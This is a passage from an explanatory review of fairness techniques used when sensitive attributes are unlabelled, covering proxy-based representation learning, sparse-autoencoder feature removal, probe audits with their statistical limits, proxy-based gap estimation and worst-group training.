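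The expert can also sort a feature into the wrong set. If working hours go into x_c although sex influences them, the decoder gets some information about sex from the hours, and the penalty in step 3 pushes that information out of z, so the stand-in misses part of what it should capture. The opposite mistake, putting age into x_d, only adds harmless information to z and usually lowers accuracy a little. Grari and colleagues therefore advise experts to put doubtful features into x_d. They tested eight incomplete or wrong versions of the sorting on Adult, including both of these mistakes, and each time SRCVAE did about as well as the best competing method or better.

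### Self-descriptions in place of labels

Text often comes with other text by the same person. Shao and colleagues use this in H-SAL, a method for predicting whether readers will find an answer on Stack Exchange helpful. A model that makes this prediction should judge the answer, but its code of the answer may also reflect the author's country or standing on the site. H-SAL uses the author's profile to find the directions in the code that carry such information:

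1. A language model turns each question and answer into a vector x, and the author's profile into a vector h.
2. The method computes the cross-covariance matrix Ω, the average of x·hᵀ over all examples. Each entry shows how one number in x varies with one number in h.
3. A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions u₁, u₂, … in x that covary most with the profiles.
4. The method removes the first k of these directions from every x, leaving x − UUᵀx, where the columns of U are u₁ to u_k.
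5. A logistic regression learns to predict helpfulness from what remains.

Step 4 removes the same directions from every text, so the finished system can also evaluate answers written by people without a profile. But those directions come only from users who wrote a profile, and they may not suit people who didn't.

SAL, the method on which H-SAL builds, works in the same way but uses labels for the sensitive variable in place of h. Shao and colleagues compared the two on four Stack Exchange communities with three language models. They studied five characteristics of the author: gender, country, type of display name, reputation on the site, and level of activity. Their measure of unfairness compares groups on how often the classifier recognises helpful answers and how often it recognises unhelpful ones, so it is close to equalized odds. Averaged over the four communities, the results were:

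| Characteristic | Gap before removal | Gap with labels (SAL) | Gap with profiles (H-SAL) | Accuracy lost, SAL | Accuracy lost, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 5.9 points | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 points | 1.7 |
| Gender | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Country | 9.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Reputation | 9.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Activity | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Profiles gave a smaller gap than labels in 13 of 20 combinations of characteristic and community, the same gap in 2 and a larger one in 5. The clearest success was for country on Stack Overflow, the programming community, where the gap fell from 11.5 points to 3.4 with labels and 2.0 with profiles. On the community for English usage, neither method changed the gap for country much, and it stayed above 9 points.

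Shao and colleagues suggest that profiles do well because they contain richer cues than labels, such as place names, employers and signs of seniority. But H-SAL also removed 50 directions in these tests, while SAL removed only about one for each of the two to five groups. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the choice of directions matters. Still, the comparison does not show that profiles would beat labels if both methods removed the same number of directions.

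The results for display names suggest that the amount matters a good deal. The researchers sorted names into five clusters and tested how well a classifier could predict an author's cluster from the profile. Its accuracy was between 22% and 40%, no better than always choosing the largest cluster. Yet H-SAL had its largest advantage over SAL on this characteristic. It is hard to see how profiles that barely predict the name could identify name-related information so well.

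The gender results are weak evidence either way. Shao and colleagues inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales. For SuperUser, a community for computer users, this left only 188 test cases for each gender. The standard error of a gap measured on so few cases is about 7 points, larger than any difference between methods. The classifiers in the gender test were also right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

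### When the proxy misses the sensitive variable

H-SAL assumes that if the text covaries with s, and the profiles covary with s, then the text and the profiles covary in overlapping directions. Shao and colleagues give two counterexamples. In the first, the text reflects both s and the profile, but these are unrelated to each other:

x = A·s + B·h, with s and h independent

For example, an answer might reveal its author's country and profession, while the profile includes only the profession. If the two are independent, H-SAL removes the traces of profession but not those of country.

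The second counterexample uses yes-or-no variables. Let x be 1 when s and h differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose s and h are each 1 half the time and agree for 80% of people. Then x is 1 for 20% of people whatever the value of s, and the same holds for h. The profile h is a good proxy for s, but x covaries with neither s nor h.

This second case is harmless by itself, because x alone reveals nothing about s, but a small change makes it harmful. Suppose a is a coin toss and the code consists of two numbers, a and a second number that is 1 when a and s differ and 0 otherwise. Neither number covaries with s, so H-SAL removes nothing, even if the profile contains s itself. Yet anyone who compares the two numbers can recover s exactly. SAL would also fail here, even with labels, because both methods detect only linear relationships. The logistic regression in Shao and colleagues' tests could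 not exploit such a pattern, but a neural network could.

Shao and colleagues also prove a condition under which the assumption must hold to some extent. Suppose the text and the profile have a correlation of a along their best-matched directions, and the profile and s have a correlation of b. If these directions coincide within the profile and the correlations are not negative, then the text and s must have a correlation of at least

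ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

whenever this is positive. With a = b = 0.9, the guaranteed correlation is 0.62. With a = b = 0.7, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. In general, a² + b² has to exceed 1. Gender predictions from the profiles were right at most 75% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between text and profile would then have to exceed 0.87 before the result guaranteed any overlap.

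The tests of FairSplit with wrong labels suggest that using such predictions as labels for a supervised method would work badly, because at least a quarter of the labels would be wrong. Using the profile vectors directly avoids having to assign each person to a group.

### Human inspection of features

People can also inspect what each part of a code represents. With a VAE trained on photographs of faces, a developer can change one dimension and see how the decoded face changes. Higgins and colleagues found a dimension that mixed age with sex this way. A language model's internal vectors are harder to inspect because most of their individual numbers respond to many unrelated things.

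A sparse autoencoder rewrites each such vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that contains many more directions than the vector has dimensions. It learns the dictionary without labels, by reconstructing the vectors as accurately as possible under a penalty on the number of directions used. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a single recognisable concept.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features to correct a classifier. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

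1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy on its training data depends on each feature, and keep the most important ones.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each of these features most strongly, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

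They tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn to predict either profession or gender. The researchers judged 55 of the classifier's 67 important features irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They made these judgments without gender labels, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

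The original experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated it on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agrees with the person's gender, and 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

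| Model | Version | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original classifier | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
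| Gemma-2-9B | Original classifier | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT with retraining | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |

On the Gemma models, removing features hid gender, but the classifier predicted professions poorly until the researchers retrained it. That retraining worked is good evidence that they had removed the right features. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the retrained classifier would probably have used gender again if much information about it had remained easy to extract.

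Human judgement also compared well with labels. When Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose the 55 features to remove, overall accuracy was the same, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. Human inspection depended on the sparse autoencoder, however. The researchers tried to apply SHIFT to the model's individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

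The main advantage of inspection is that nobody has to name the sensitive variable in advance. Someone reading through the features of a hiring model might notice one that responds to signs of a stammer, even if the developer had never considered stammering. They still have to recognise the feature as a problem, which is easy with biographies because they are full of pronouns and gendered words.

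### Characteristics that are harder to see

Race in medical records is a harder case. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mention the patient's race. They used race labels to find the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. This feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

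Removing this feature helped in a simple task. When the researchers asked a model to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients it described were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%.

The approach largely failed on realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient is at risk of a condition. Removing all the features whose descriptions concerned race (seven in one model and nine in another) changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference between Black and white patients in four of five tests, but overcorrected in the fifth.

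Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts in these tasks. If so, removing a feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black patients, would discard medical evidence, but keeping it might leave information about race in place. An inspector could not tell by looking at the feature whether the model uses it as medical evidence or as information about race.

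Feature descriptions can be misleading. A public database described one feature as concerning vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Developers therefore need to examine features on text from their own field, and that text may contain private information.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran into a similar problem with mortgage applications. They gave language models pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. The decisions showed no racial bias, but the models' internal vectors differed, and artificially strengthening the difference could reverse nearly all decisions in some tests. They could not trace the difference to particular features of a sparse autoencoder, so someone checking the features one by one would probably have missed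 it.

Some related methods still need labels. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled faces or captions, but it needs group labels to choose which features to switch off, because it selects those active for at least 90% of one group but not of any other. In a test of image search by occupation, one version roughly halved a measure of how far the results favoured one group, from 33.5 to 16.2. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried to choose features with CLIP scores, which measure how well an image and a text match, but the scores did not identify the relevant features.

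There is also no reliable automatic way to tell which sparse autoencoder will separate a sensitive concept well. Researchers often use a benchmark derived from SHIFT, which measures how much removing features reduces bias. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at the standard settings the benchmark score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, the benchmark gave better autoencoders lower scores at some settings.

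### The privacy objection

A person who chose not to state their religion may object if a company works it out anyway. The better SRCVAE works, the stronger this objection becomes. Grari and colleagues treat the clear separation of men and women in their plot as a sign of success. If the sensitive variable were ethnic origin, the same plot would show that the insurer had reconstructed information it was not allowed to ask for.

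The inference does not have to be very accurate to matter. Hardly any of the hospital notes Ahsan and Wallace studied mentioned race, but a single feature was stronger for a randomly chosen Black patient than for a randomly chosen white patient 63% of the time in one model and 72% in the other. A feature unrelated to race would give 50%.

Grari and colleagues point out that SRCVAE uses the stand-in only during training. This limits the risk. The encoder also needs y as an input, so the insurer could not apply it directly to a new customer whose claims are still unknown. But the insurer would have inferred something about every past customer in the training data, and could keep the results and the encoder.

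Shao and colleagues reply that they aim to make models rely less on sensitive information, not to infer or reconstruct it. They accept that others could misuse such methods to profile people, and they present theirs strictly as tools for measuring and reducing unfairness. The design of H-SAL partly supports this reply, since the method never assigns anyone to a group and uses only averages over many users. However, the directions it removes are those in which a text reveals most about its author's profile. Anyone who has the matrix U can keep these directions and discard the rest, whatever the method's stated purpose.

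Inspecting features creates the least new information about individuals, because the inspector can read general text without looking at any applicant's file. But the features become easier to misuse once someone has worked out what they mean.

A good counterargument is that the minority drivers who paid extra in the insurance example gain little from a privacy rule that also prevents anyone from noticing or correcting the surcharge.

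This argument supports addressing hidden bias, but it does not show that inferring s is the best way to do so. Article 9 probably covers a stand-in for ethnic origin, so the insurer would need the same kind of legal permission as for recorded labels. Recorded labels give better results, and people know that they supplied them. A code called z, by contrast, could easily fall outside the access controls and deletion deadlines that apply to a column called "ethnic origin". Grari and colleagues also mention methods that use encrypted sensitive data to train on s without showing the developer anyone's value, but people must still be willing to provide that data.

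Synthetic examples can make up for missing labels in language models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports hiring tests in which interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The researchers used a simple synthetic data set to find directions for race and gender inside the models, so they did not have to infer any real applicant's race or gender. Neutralising these directions reduced the differences to typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. An insurer could not easily copy this approach. To invent realistic customer records, it would need to know how ethnic origin influences addresses, occupations and cars, the same knowledge SRCVAE needs from its expert.

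## Checking whether the sensitive influence has gone

After removing the sensitive part of a code, a developer still has to check whether anyone can work out s from what remains, and whether the predictions differ between groups. If the remaining code is independent of s, every predictor built on it satisfies demographic parity. But a predictor can also satisfy demographic parity when the code still contains information about s, because it may not use that information.

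A bank that trains one predictor and keeps the code to itself mainly needs to check the predictions. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells codes to other companies. Some buyers care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. The owner can test only the code, because the buyers have not made their predictions yet.

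### The audit procedure

The usual test of a code is a probe, a classifier trained on the finished code to predict s. Creager and colleagues used probes to audit FFVAE, which reserves one dimension of its code for each sensitive variable. An audit along the same lines has six steps:

1. Set aside people whose s is known and whom the encoder did not see in training. Use some of them to train the probes and the predictor, and the rest to test them.
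2. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the audit can change the code.
3. Train a probe to predict s from the sensitive part alone. It should succeed.
4. Train a second probe to predict s from the remainder. Ideally it does no better than chance.
5. Train the real predictor of y on the remainder.
6. Compare the predictor's positive rates between groups, or its error rates if the aim is equalized odds. Repeat this for combinations of groups, such as women over 60.

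Step 3 also partly checks the probe. If a probe fails on both parts, the encoder may have discarded s, or the probe may be too simple or have too few training examples. The probe should receive the code in every form that a user could obtain. With FairNVT's noisy codes, that includes the average of many draws.

When y and s are correlated, the probe in step 4 should beat chance even if the separation is perfect. Suppose y = 1 for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, as in the earlier example. A probe that sees only y can guess "A" when y = 1 and "B" when y = 0, and be right for 70% of each group. To find leakage beyond this, the auditor can run the probe separately among people with y = 1 and people with y = 0. A part that holds only y won't help the probe tell the groups apart in either set.

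### From probe accuracy to the largest possible gap

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy in the two groups. It is a better measure than ordinary accuracy when one group is small. If group B makes up 5% of people, a probe that always predicts "A" has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Madras and colleagues prove that the best probe's score limits the demographic parity gap of every yes-or-no predictor that uses the code. Take any such predictor and call the group with the higher positive rate A. Now use the predictor as a probe, guessing "A" when ŷ = 1 and "B" when ŷ = 0. Its balanced accuracy is

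½ [P(ŷ = 1 | A) + P(ŷ = 0 | B)] = ½ [1 + P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B)] = ½ (1 + gap)

The best probe is at least as accurate as this one, so

gap ≤ 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

A predictor that answers "yes" whenever the best probe guesses "A" reaches the limit. If the best probe scores 64%, the largest possible gap is 0.28. In the earlier example where the y-part has a 35% error rate, that part is positive for 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The best probe therefore scores 56%, so the limit is 0.12, which is the gap found there.

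A similar limit applies to equalized odds if the probe also receives y. Suppose the best probe scores 53% among people with y = 0 and 55% among people with y = 1. The difference in false positive rates is then at most 6 points, and the difference in false negative rates is at most 10 points. With more than two groups, an auditor can apply the formula to each pair. The formula does not cover predictors that combine the code with other data, such as an address.

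### What a weak probe misses

An auditor can only use the best probe they managed to train, not the best possible one. If its balanced accuracy is 64%, a gap of about 28 points is possible, because the probe's own guesses have that gap. A better probe might find a larger one. Madras and colleagues similarly point out that if the adversary they use in training is too weak, the data owner underestimates how unfair a buyer's predictions could be.

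FairSplit trains an encoder to keep information about s out of the part of the code used for prediction, and its results show how much the choice of probe matters. Shkabrii and colleagues tried to predict sex from that part with a logistic regression and with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 256 units. On codes built on the frozen CLIP model, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy was between 50% and 64%, depending on the target, while the neural network's was between 89.0% and 97.2%.

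The next table compares two of their models. The second uses ResNet-18, a smaller image network that they trained together with the split. The limits come from the formula above.

| Model and target | Linear probe | Limit from linear probe | Non-linear probe | Limit from non-linear probe | Measured parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, wavy hair | 64.4% | 29 points | 94.8% | 90 points | 26.6 points |
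| ResNet-18, attractive | 88.2% | 76 points | 94.5% | 89 points | 18.3 points |

Both predictors were linear. The wavy hair predictor came close to the largest gap that the linear probe suggests, while the attractiveness predictor used little of the sensitive information available to it. Ranking the two models by the linear probe would have put the one with the larger gap first.

The results on the Adult data show even more clearly that a model can have a small parity gap while its code can still be used to predict sex. The non-linear probe predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 78.5% to 80.6% from the codes of all nine methods, including ordinary training, although their parity gaps ranged from 0.7 to 19.4 points. The method with a gap of 0.7 points had a probe score of 79.7%, so someone else could use its code to make decisions with a gap of 59 points. A linear probe scored 60.5% on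 FairSplit's code and at least 68.9% on the others, so using that probe alone would have made FairSplit's code look much safer.

A standard linear probe can suggest that no gap is possible even when a linear predictor can produce one. In the earlier example, the code consists of a coin toss and a second number that is 1 when the toss and s differ. A logistic regression trained to predict s from this code ends up with zero weights and scores 50%. The rule "accept if at least one of the two numbers is 1" is also linear, yet it accepts everyone with s = 1 and only half of those with s = 0. A nonlinear predictor that accepts people when the two numbers differ has a gap of 100 points.

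Many methods for erasing a characteristic from a code are guaranteed to work only against certain predictors. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods with guarantees against linear predictors, one with a guarantee against quadratic predictors and one that relies on a chosen kernel. If a linear probe fails after linear erasure, this mostly confirms that the software ran correctly. KINDER itself equalises a chosen set of group statistics after a non-linear transformation, and guarantees full independence only under further assumptions.

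A reasonable audit therefore uses several kinds of probe, such as a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network at least as large as any likely predictor. The auditor should choose among them using data separate from the test set, since the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck.

### How many labels an audit needs

A measured gap is uncertain because the audit covers only some people. If n_A and n_B people from the two groups take part, and their positive rates are p_A and p_B, the standard error of the gap is

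√[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For positive rates of 0.56 and 0.44, this gives:

| People per group | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12 ± 14 points |
| 1,000 | 12 ± 4 points |
| 5,000 | 12 ± 2 points |
| 20,000 | 12 ± 1 points |

With 100 people per group, the result is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 26 points. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people.

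The precision of the measured gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If 2,000 people take part but only 5% belong to group B, the margin of error is ±10 points, compared with ±4 for two groups of 1,000. Combinations of groups are smaller still, and testing them adds more comparisons. Among 20 comparisons with no true gap, on average one will look significant at the 95% level by chance.

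Checking equalized odds requires more labels, because each error rate is calculated only from people with the same value of y. Of 100 people in each group, 70 in group A and 30 in group B might have y = 1. If both groups have true positive rates of 65%, the difference between these rates has a margin of error of about ±20 points.

A small enough audit will nearly always produce an interval that includes zero, so such an interval is not evidence of fairness. The auditor can instead set a tolerable gap in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and require the whole interval to fall within it. With positive rates near 50%, meeting that 5-point limit would take about 770 people per group, even if the measured gap were exactly zero.

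Probes need labels for both training and testing. The test has the same uncertainty as before, so with 100 test subjects per group, a probe that has learned nothing would score 50% ± 7 points, giving a limit of 0 ± 14 points. Training can take far more labels. Shkabrii and colleagues fitted their probes to the codes of the training images, which numbered about 146,000 in the CLIP experiments. A company with a few hundred volunteers could roughly measure its predictor's gap, but would struggle to train a probe strong enough to rule out leakage.

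### Estimating the gap from proxies

US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards, so auditors have often inferred it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, given their surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

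*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines two ways to estimate the gap from such probabilities. The threshold method assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough, and leaves out everyone else. The weighted method counts a person with a 70% probability of being in group A as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B.

Both can be wrong. Suppose a rich and a poor neighbourhood each have 100 applicants. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one. The auditor knows only each applicant's neighbourhood. The first two rows below use Chen and colleagues' approval rates, and the third reverses the advantage in the second.

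| Approval rates (rich, poor neighbourhood) | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 100%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A: 70%, 20%; B: 80%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| A: 80%, 30%; B: 70%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The threshold method treats everyone in the rich neighbourhood as a member of A and everyone in the poor one as a member of B, so it counts the whole difference between neighbourhoods as a racial difference. The weighted method avoids this, but it assumes that neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. It overestimates the gap if B has a higher approval rate than A within neighbourhoods, and underestimates it if A has the higher rate.

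Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. When the only proxy was the racial make-up of each census tract, the threshold method overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method underestimated them. The threshold method's error tended to grow with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants excluded, from 6.5% to 63%.

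They prove that the weighted estimate is correct in large samples if the decision is independent of s among people with the same proxy values. This holds when the proxies include all of the model's inputs, because the proxies then determine the decision. The car insurer would then need accurate probabilities of ethnic origin given all of address, first name, occupation and type of car. Census data might connect ethnic origin with address, but not with type of car.

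The code could also serve as the proxy if it is the predictor's only input. An auditor could train a probe on a labelled sample to give accurate probabilities of s from the code, then apply the probe to unlabelled customers. This works only if the probability of s given the code is the same in both populations.

### Bounds from two data sets

If the condition for the weighted estimate may not hold, the auditor can calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two data sets, one containing decisions and proxies and the other containing proxies and s. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine the demographic parity gap if, for some proxy values, both the decision and s remain uncertain.

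The second row of the table above shows why. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 applicants belong to A and the bank approves 73. Only 30 applicants there belong to B, so between 43 and 70 of those approved must belong to A. In the poor neighbourhood, 30 applicants belong to A and the bank approves 27, so anywhere from none to all 27 of those approved may belong to A.

Overall, the bank therefore approves between 43 and 97 of the 100 applicants from A, and the other approvals go to B. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 points in favour of A. This range includes the true gap of 10 points, but also both wrong estimates.

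Better proxies narrow the range. If A made up 95% of one neighbourhood and 5% of the other, the same approval totals would put the gap between 36 and 56 points, which proves that A has an advantage. The range also shrinks to a single value if the proxies determine the decision, as in the first row, where everyone in the rich neighbourhood gets a loan and nobody in the poor one does.

Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgage lending when they used location and income as proxies for race. Adding a mild smoothness assumption narrowed the range for income only slightly. Genetic data gave much narrower ranges in a study of warfarin (a blood thinner) doses. Kallus and colleagues argue that a wide range is still useful as a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data.

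Another approach estimates the groups' shares without classifying individuals. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) presents such estimators as a possible way to measure group fairness while protecting individual privacy. Suppose a proxy labels 80% of each group correctly and labels half of the accepted people as A. A simple correction for its errors gives an estimated share of A among the accepted people of (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

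This correction fails in the earlier example of a stand-in that hid a gap of 40 points. There, 60 of the 80 accepted people (75%) belonged to A. The stand-in correctly classified 40 of those 60 and all 20 accepted people from B. With these error rates among accepted people, the formula gives 0.5/0.667 = 0.75, the correct share. The auditor therefore needs the stand-in's error rates separately for accepted and rejected people, which requires some people whose s and decisions are both known.

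Nobody can verify a demographic parity gap without some information about s. If a predictor accepts half of all people and the auditor knows only that the groups are equal in size, the accepted half could be group A, group B or any mixture of the two, so the gap could be anything up to 100 percentage points in either direction. The auditor can infer a limit on the gap from high accuracy only by also knowing roughly how large the groups are and how far their base rates differ, and both are facts about s.

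## How the approach compares with other fairness interventions

Fairness methods differ in how much information about s they need, not counting the final check. Some need none, some need labels during training, and a few also need to know each new person's group. *FairNet* (2025) sorts methods into these three levels and reports that its own variants generally became fairer as they gained access to s. The methods also differ in what they are designed to equalise, so two that need the same data may solve different problems.

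### Training for the worst-served group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is meant to protect whichever group a model serves worst, without knowing who belongs to it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies it to services such as speech recognition. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and a small group of speakers with an unusual accent hardly affects that average. If those speakers stop using the service, the next version is trained on data from even fewer of them.

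The developer first chooses α, the share of the smallest group to protect. Training then minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the people in the data could produce, within this limit:

average of (weight − 1)² ≤ (1/α − 1)²

With α = 0.2, the weights' average squared departure from 1 can be at most 16. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up 20% of people gives its members a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0, for an average squared departure of 0.2 · 4² + 0.8 · 1² = 4. This is within the limit, which means the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's average loss. The same is true of every group of this size or larger, so lowering the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the average loss of each one.

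In practice, training minimises

C · √E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²] + η

where ℓ is one person's loss, C depends on α, and η is a threshold. People with a loss below η have no influence. If η is 0.5, someone with a loss of 1.5 has ten times as much influence on the model as someone with a loss of 0.6.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that people left in proportion to its errors. With ordinary training, accuracy for the minority group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept it at about 80%. They also built autocomplete systems from tweets in two dialects and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers. Based on this feedback, they estimated that DRO would raise median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share of these users willing to continue would rise from 70% to 85%, with a slight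 drop for the other users.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives extra weight to people with a high loss, but a high loss can also mean that someone's recorded outcome is wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it gives extra weight to may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use a second model, the adversary, to find badly served people. It takes each person's features and true outcome as input and assigns weights that make the first model's loss as high as possible, while the first model learns to reduce the weighted loss. Because the adversary computes the weights from features and outcomes, it can more easily raise the weights of a group they describe, such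 as drivers in the north who made no claim, than those of scattered recording errors. Lahoti and colleagues report notable improvements for the worst-served protected groups on several data sets.

### Why better worst-group accuracy is not demographic parity

A perfect predictor makes no errors in any group, so no worst-group method can improve on it. But with the earlier base rates of 70% and 30%, a perfect predictor has a demographic parity gap of 40 points.

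The two aims can conflict even when base rates are equal. In the earlier lending example, one predictor accepts anyone with a repaid loan or a good questionnaire result. It is right for 85% of the group with access to loans and 70% of the excluded group. A predictor that uses only the questionnaire is right for 70% of both. Dropping the loan record would therefore close a parity gap of 15 points, but it would not improve the worst-group accuracy that a worst-group method optimizes.

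When base rates are equal, the gap is still at most the sum of the two groups' error rates. Reducing the maximum error rate across the groups from 30% to 10% therefore lowers the largest possible gap from 60 percentage points to 20.

In their survey, Wan and colleagues list worst-group performance as the only group measure of fairness for cases where the sensitive variable s is unknown. Here, "unknown" means that s is unavailable during training, not when measuring the result.

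### Repeating rare examples

An encoder can also help a developer find unusual training examples. *Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores* (2021) describes a debiasing VAE that Amini and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make face detection work across skin colours. One encoder serves both a classifier and a VAE. During training, the procedure counts how common each value is in every dimension of the code, and draws a photograph with probability proportional to

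1/(f₁ + a) · 1/(f₂ + a) · …

where fⱼ is the share of photographs with a similar value in dimension j, and a is a small constant that limits the effect. If one dimension represents skin tone and 20% of the faces are dark, each dark face is about four times as likely to be drawn as a light one, and the classifier sees about equal numbers of both.

This procedure leaves skin tone in the latent code and is not designed to achieve parity. It also repeats photographs that are rare for harmless reasons, such as an odd background. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) applies the same procedure to facial expressions, where the goal is balanced accuracy.

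Disentangling the code can make this method worse. Suppose two characteristics each occur in half of all faces, and 90% of faces have both or neither. In a disentangled code, each value occurs in 50% of faces, so the method gives every face the same weight, including those with the rare combinations. A dimension that encoded the difference between the two characteristics would distinguish the rare combinations from the common ones.

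### Using other recorded characteristics

A developer without s may still have many other labels. SRCVAE and H-SAL use recorded features or profiles to build a stand-in for s. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, instead look for characteristics on which the model already performs unevenly. Their method, NPAD, works as follows:

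1. Train an ordinary model, for example to detect neckties in photographs.
2. Compare its accuracy across the values of every other label, such as "big nose", and select the label with the largest difference.
3. Optionally select a second label that is statistically independent of the first.
4. Train the encoder to form a separate, compact cluster for every combination of the target and the selected labels, then train a new classifier on its codes.

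The two measures of bias that Majumdar and colleagues use both amount to the difference in accuracy between groups. For men and women in CelebA, it was:

| Target | Ordinary training | NPAD, one label | NPAD, two labels | Same training with labels for sex | Correlation of the two selected labels with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 18.0 points | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 0.19 and 0.42 |
| Sideburns | 12.0 points | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.79 and 0.02 |
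| Grey hair | 5.9 points | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.11 and 0.07 |

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the gains to the correlation between the selected labels and sex. This correlation does not explain the last row, where labels almost unrelated to sex did nearly as well as labels for sex itself.

A weak baseline is a more likely explanation. On LFWA, another set of face photographs, the ordinary model for "bangs" predicted "no" for all 6,880 test images. On CelebA, the ordinary models and a rival method had identical results for all three targets, which suggests that they too always predicted "no". A model that always predicts "no" for neckties is almost always right about women but often wrong about men, so any training that improves its recognition of neckties will narrow that difference.

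NPAD also did better than Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting on LFWA. The accuracy difference between the sexes, averaged over the targets, was 7.4 points with NPAD and 9.4 with adversarial reweighting, while overall accuracy was 84.5% and 80.3% respectively. None of these figures measures demographic parity. A selected label with a 0.79 correlation with sex comes close to recording sex, so the privacy objection to stand-ins applies here too.

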